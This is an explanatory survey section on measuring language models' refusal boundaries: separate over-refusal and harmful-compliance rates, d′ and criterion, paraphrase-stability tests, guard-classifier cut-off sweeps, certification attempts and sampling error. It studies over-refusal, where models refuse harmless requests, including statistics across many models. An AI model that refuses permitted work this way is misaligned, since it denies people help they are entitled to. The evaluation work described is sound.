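Su and colleagues compared FISOR with B2R under cost limits of 5 and 10, which leave few safe runs to learn from. Both methods stayed within the limit on all six tasks, and B2R got a higher reward on each. On BallCircle and AntVelocity, however, B2R's cost reached 98% and 99% of the limit, while FISOR incurred none. B2R's policy is better if the cost stands for wear or energy, but if each unit of cost is a collision, FISOR's is better on those two tasks despite its lower reward.

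## Testing both sides of the boundary

A good average can hide a misplaced boundary in a language model, just as it can in a controller. Suppose a test contains harmless requests spread evenly from 0 to 0.5 on the harm scale, and the intended threshold is 0.5. A model with a sharp boundary at 0.45 refuses 10% of them. A model with a blurred boundary centred on 0.5, with a steepness of k = 14, also refuses 10%, so the over-refusal rate alone doesn't show that the first model's boundary is misplaced.

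The two models differ on harmful requests. If these requests lie evenly between 0.5 and 1, the first model answers none of them and the second answers 10%. Each side of the boundary needs its own error rate, because a pooled rate can hide which kind of error a model makes. Sharp boundaries at 0.45 and 0.55 both give 95% accuracy, but the one at 0.45 causes only over-refusal and the one at 0.55 causes only harmful compliance.

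The error rates on the two sides don't measure how sharp the boundary is. A model that gets 10% wrong on each side may have a blurred boundary, or a sharp one that is too low for medical questions and too high for political ones. Repeating each request, both verbatim and reworded, shows which it is.

### A test procedure

1. Set some subjects aside before generating any training data, and write boundary pairs about them. Have people label both halves without seeing the intended labels.
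2. Send each half several times to the complete system, including any guard model, at the settings that users will get. Report over-refusal and harmful compliance separately for each subject.
3. Add requests graded by harm level, to estimate where the boundary falls and how steep it is.
4. Reword each request in several ways and count how often the decision changes.
5. If the model gives a score, choose the cut-off on one part of the test set and measure both errors on the rest.

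### Strictness and discrimination

A model can refuse more harmful requests because it recognises them better or because it refuses more of everything. Signal detection theory separates the two. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, F the share of harmless ones that it refuses, and z the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.975) = 1.96. Then

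d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½·[z(H) + z(F)].

A higher d′ means that refusals separate the two kinds of request better. A lower c means that the model refuses more readily, and c is zero when both errors are equally common. When López-Ávila and colleagues added boundary pairs to their political training data, d′ on the held-out pairs rose from 1.84 to 2.89 and c rose from −0.48 to 0.29, so the model separated the requests better and refused less readily.

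In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested 13 models with eight kinds of system prompt and found that the prompts mostly changed strictness. Average c was 0.55 with prompts that emphasised answering and 0.30 with prompts that emphasised refusing, and it was lower with the refusing prompts in every model. Average d′ ranged only from 2.25 to 2.46 across the kinds of prompt they singled out as different. A developer who sees fewer harmful answers after adding a prompt that emphasises refusing has therefore probably moved the boundary without making it more accurate.

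Scores for d′ are comparable only on the same test prompts, since blatant examples raise d′ for any model. The highest possible score also depends on the number of prompts. Gupta and Tanwisuth used 850 for the open-weight models but only 28 to 30 for the three proprietary ones. To avoid infinite values, the usual correction adds 0.5 to each count of refusals and 1 to each total. With this correction, a perfect model scores 3.7 on 14 harmful and 14 harmless prompts, and 6.0 on 600 harmful and 250 harmless prompts.

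### Scoring pairs and graded requests

Scoring the halves of a boundary pair together gives information that the separate rates lack:

| Harmful half | Harmless half | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | Answered | None |
| Refused | Refused | Boundary too low for this subject |
| Answered | Answered | Boundary too high for this subject |
| Answered | Refused | Model relies on some other feature, such as wording |

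In the political test, the trained model refused the harmful request in 87.72% of pairs and the harmless one in 4.16%. It therefore handled both requests correctly in 83.6% to 87.7% of pairs, depending on how often both errors occurred in the same pair.

Pairs show whether the boundary passes between two requests, but not how close it is to either. A test needs several levels of harm to measure that distance. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) has a suitable design. It uses 300 requests on ten topics at five harm levels, with two paraphrases of each request and twice as many requests at the middle level as at any other.

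Two neighbouring levels are enough for a rough estimate. If L₁ and L₂ are the log-odds of refusal at levels x₁ and x₂, then

k = (L₂ − L₁)/(x₂ − x₁) and b = x₁ − L₁/k.

A model that refuses 12% of requests at level 2 and 88% at level 3 has its boundary at 2.5, with k of about 4 per level. If the policy puts the threshold at 3, the boundary is half a level too low. The estimate of k needs checking because a 50% refusal rate at one level can mean either that the model refuses each request half the time or that it always refuses half of the requests and never refuses the others. Only the first is a blurred boundary, and running each request several times will distinguish the two cases.

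### Stability under paraphrase

In December 2025, *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* introduced a test made of paraphrase neighbourhoods. The researchers drew 2,000 seed prompts, harmless requests that look harmful, from OR-Bench and two similar collections. They generated five variants of each by changing words, tone or the strength of alarming terms. A variant had to pass three checks:

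- Its embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 with the seed's.
- It shared no more than 90% of its characters with the seed, by a standard overlap measure.
- Its average risk score from three automatic classifiers lay between 0.30 and 0.70.

About 10,000 prompts remained. For each prompt that a model refused, the researchers found the five most similar prompts that it had answered. They then computed a *confusion index*, a weighted average of how much the refused prompt differed from those five in word embeddings (weight 0.4), word probabilities (0.1) and perplexity (0.5). Perplexity measures how unexpected the whole text is to the model. The *confusion rate* is the share of refused prompts with an index of at least 0.75.

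| Model | Prompts refused | Confusion rate among refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 50.13% |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.1% | 47.92% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.29% | 41.30% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.65% | 40.88% |
| o3 | 8.15% | 29.70% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.81% | 20.70% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.81% | 6.10% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.90% | 2.45% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.66% | 0.40% |

Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B refuse almost equally often, but their confusion rates differ a hundredfold. The researchers conclude that refusal rates don't measure how consistent the boundary is. That is true in principle, but these numbers are weak evidence for it.

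The index rises as the refused prompt and its neighbours become less alike, so two almost identical prompts with opposite verdicts, the clearest contradiction possible, would score near zero. The cut-off of 0.75 also exaggerates the contrast between models, because the nine models' average indices are all close to it, ranging only from 0.670 to 0.754. If the scores follow a bell curve, lowering the cut-off to 0.70 would give rates of about 83% for Mistral 7B and 19% for Qwen3 8B, a ratio of about four.

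Some of the study's comparisons also rest on very few refusals. For Mistral 7B, the researchers report more confusion on low-risk paraphrases (59.4%) than on high-risk ones (27.8%). Based on the group sizes, these rates correspond to 19 of 32 refusals and 5 of 18. Another low-risk group, with less overlap in wording, had a rate of 27.3%, or 3 of 11.

The neighbourhoods are still useful, and a developer can score them more simply by counting those in which the model refuses some versions of a prompt and answers others. People should first check that the versions mean the same thing, because the two prompts in a boundary pair could easily have a similarity above 0.60.

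*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) applies a count of this kind to guard models that classify answers as safe or unsafe. Its *label flip rate* is the share of answers for which at least one paraphrase changes the verdict. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41. Across six guards, paraphrasing changed the verdict on under 1% of the answers that a guard had classified as safe with high confidence, but on 36% to 75% of those it had classified as unsafe with high confidence. Several of the rates for the unsafe group are round numbers such as 50% and 75%, which suggests that the group contained few answers.

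The flip rate rises with the number of paraphrases in the test. If each paraphrase independently has a 5% chance of changing the verdict, five paraphrases give a flip rate of 23% and fifteen give 54%. A guard with a low flip rate can also be inaccurate. When Pinneri and Louizos trained guards to match the average score of each set of paraphrases, verdicts flipped less often, partly because the guards called almost everything safe, and accuracy fell. Paraphrase tests measure consistency, so they have to be used alongside the two error rates.

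### Sweeping the cut-off

Operators can move a guard model's cut-off, so testing only the default of 0.5 gives little information about how the guard would perform at another setting. In a sweep, the developer sorts the held-out items by score and, at every possible cut-off, calculates recall (the share of harmful items that the guard flags) and the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless items that it flags). A service that can tolerate false alarms on 1% of harmless requests then needs the recall at the cut-off that produces that rate.

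*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, October 2025) compares classifiers that write out their reasoning before a verdict with the same classifiers answering directly. Reasoning generally improved average accuracy. But for a version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned to detect unsafe content, recall at a 1% false-alarm rate was 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without.

| Llama 3 8B with reasoning | False-alarm rate | Recall |
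|---|---|---|
| Default cut-off | 15.3% | 76.9% |
| Stricter cut-off | 5% | 46.0% |
| Stricter cut-off | 3% | 32.2% |
| Stricter cut-off | 1% | 13.8% |

Reasoning made the classifier more confident whether it was right or wrong. In one example, a different, untuned Llama model gave a harmless message a 9% chance of being unsafe at first and 99% by the end of its reasoning. Suppose 800 of 1,000 harmful messages and 30 of 1,000 harmless ones score above 0.99. A 1% limit on false alarms allows only ten, so the cut-off has to fall within this group. If the order within the group is random, a cut-off that flags ten of the 30 harmless messages flags only about 267 of the 800 harmful ones, and recall falls from 80% to 27%.

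The effect of reasoning varies between tasks. On one test of whether answers about COVID-19 were faithful to their sources, reasoning raised recall at a 1% false-alarm rate from 26.6% to 70.6%, because the model made few confident errors on this test. Averaging the scores with and without reasoning raised recall further, to 79.2%. Averaging helped less for safety classification. With an untuned Qwen2.5 32B, recall at the same false-alarm rate was 24.1% with reasoning, 36.1% without it and 33.0% with the average.

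The confidence a model states in its output is a poor substitute for a score computed from its token probabilities. Chegini and colleagues measured a recall of 10.0% with stated confidence and 30.6% with token probabilities for QwQ-32B without reasoning. Many items receive the same stated figure, so no cut-off can separate them.

Researchers should choose the cut-off on different data from the data they use to measure the final result, because the cut-off that scores best on a small test set does so partly by luck. With 250 harmless prompts, a 1% limit on false alarms allows only two, so one unusual prompt can move the cut-off a long way.

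Calibration data can also support a statistical guarantee. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) aims to keep the share of missed attacks below α with a probability of at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration data. If the cut-off is fixed in advance, then for α = 1% and δ = 5% the developer needs 299 randomly drawn harmful examples with no misses, or 473 with one miss. *C-SafeGen* (2026) notes that such guarantees assume *exchangeability*, which roughly means that new inputs resemble the calibration inputs. Attackers who search for gaps in the guard violate this assumption.

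### Formal guarantees for guard classifiers

In *Beyond Red-Teaming* (May 2026), Kezins, Ekka and colleagues try to prove that a guard flags every point in a region, rather than test one prompt at a time. Each point is a possible last hidden state x, the list of numbers from which the guard computes its score σ(w·x + b), where w contains one weight per number and b is a constant.

They collect the hidden states of 10,000 known harmful prompts and draw a box around them, or several boxes around clusters of them. The lowest score in a box is at the corner that takes the lower limit of every coordinate with a positive weight and the upper limit of every coordinate with a negative one. If that corner scores above the cut-off, so does every point in the box. For example, suppose the weights are 2 and −1, b is 0, and the coordinates run from 1 to 3 and from 0 to 1. The lowest score is then σ(2·1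 − 1·1) = 0.73, which is above a cut-off of 0.5, so the box is certified. If the second coordinate can reach 4, the lowest score is 0.12 and the proof fails.

Kezins and colleagues built classifiers from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and the proof failed for every arrangement of boxes on all three. They say this proves the classifiers have safety holes, but some of the prompts used to draw the boxes already scored between 0.002 and 0.070. A box that contains a misclassified prompt can never pass, so running the classifiers on those prompts would have revealed the same weakness.

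Their second method replaces the boxes with a mixture of bell-shaped distributions fitted to the harmful hidden states, and calculates what share of the mixture scores above the cut-off. That share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering BERT's cut-off from 0.48 to 0.13 raised its share to 100%, but the reported precision and recall imply that it also raised false alarms from 6 to 59 out of 100 harmless test prompts. A guarantee that covers only harmful inputs does not limit over-refusal, because a classifier that flags every prompt would satisfy it.

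Even a successful proof would cover only the classifier's final layer and the chosen region. It would not show that a new harmful prompt produces a hidden state inside that region. The percentages also depend on how well the mixture fits. Llama flagged all 100 harmful test prompts, although its coverage estimated from the mixture was 80%. The method is useful for finding weak regions to test further, but it cannot replace testing held-out prompts on both sides of the boundary.

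### Sampling error

For a refusal rate p measured on n independent prompts, the usual 95% margin is

1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n).

López-Ávila and colleagues report that one model refused 13 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, or 5.2%. The margin of error is 2.8 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a true rate between about 2.4% and 8.0%. They also report a 4.16% refusal rate on 1,539 harmless halves, which is 64 refusals, with a margin of 1.0 point. When there are few refusals, the Wilson interval is more reliable than the formula used for these margins. For 13 refusals in 250 prompts, it runs from 3.1% to 8.7%. Even if a model refused none of the 250 prompts, its true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.2%.

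These margins assume that the prompts are independent, but paraphrases of the same prompt are not. If verdicts within groups of five paraphrases have a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the estimate is 1 + 4·0.8 = 4.2 times as large as for independent prompts, so 10,000 prompts give about as much precision as 2,400 independent ones. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) accounts for this by resampling base prompts and keeping all the responses to each one together.

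The margins also don't cover variation between training runs. López-Ávila and colleagues found that changing only the random seed could change the XSTest refusal rate by up to 8 points. When they replaced the harmless training answers, the rate fell by 10 points, from 15.2% to 5.2%, which is only slightly more than the seed alone could change it. The result is more convincing because the rate fell even further with a second training mixture, from 25.2% to 4.4%. The difference between 5.2% and 4.4% is two prompts, too few to show that either mixture did better.

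### How a test can mislead

A judge model's errors distort low rates most. If the true over-refusal rate is 4% and the judge mistakes 2% of helpful answers for refusals, the measured rate is almost 6%. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, a manual check confirmed 63 of 67 responses that a filter had marked as refusals. Developers should also check a sample of the responses marked as answers to find refusals the filter missed.

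Using the same judge for training and testing hides the judge's errors. López-Ávila and colleagues used WildGuard both to select training answers and to measure refusals. If WildGuard misclassifies evasive answers as helpful, the model can learn to evade, and the test will count its evasions as successes. Their evaluation code also counts any unreadable WildGuard verdict as a non-refusal, which can make over-refusal look lower than it is. Li and colleagues reduce the risk of shared errors by building their data with Qwen3Guard and Gemini but scoring over-refusal with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

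A second judge is useful only if it measures the same thing as the first. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), a refusal detector and Llama Guard disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 answers to harmful requests. In 92% of these disagreements, the detector found no refusal but Llama Guard rated the answer safe. Calculating harmful compliance as 100% minus the refusal rate would have counted all of those answers as harmful.

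Test prompts can leak into training as exact copies, as rewrites or as a list of categories. Lu and colleagues trained on XSTest's safe prompts and then tested on them. Leaked categories alone can have a large effect, and a search for identical sentences would not detect them. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 9B on WildJailbreak, whose plain harmless prompts follow XSTest's categories. The model then refused 6.0% of XSTest's safe prompts but 56.3% of FalseReject's.

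The held-out political pairs have a similar weakness. They came from an earlier version of the training pipeline, so their narrow margin of error, 1.0 point, applies to similar prompts and not to political questions from real users. A smaller set written by people can be better evidence, even with a wider margin.

Some tests no longer distinguish between models. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined scores for 81 models and found that three of the four relevant data sets were saturated, meaning that nearly all the models scored at the top. The fourth, HarmBench, combined several behaviours into one score.

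Testing both sides of the boundary can be wasted if researchers choose a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from partway through training, by its results on only one side. In the political experiments, the checkpoint with the fewest unsafe answers also refused 74% of XSTest's safe prompts. The ceiling on harmful compliance used to choose the training mixture should also apply when choosing a checkpoint.

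The chosen checkpoint also needs a test on prompts that weren't used to choose it. Suppose twelve checkpoints all have a true over-refusal rate of 5.2%, and a developer measures each on a different set of 250 prompts. The lowest measured rate will average about 2.9% by luck. Using the same prompts for every checkpoint usually reduces this bias but does not remove it.
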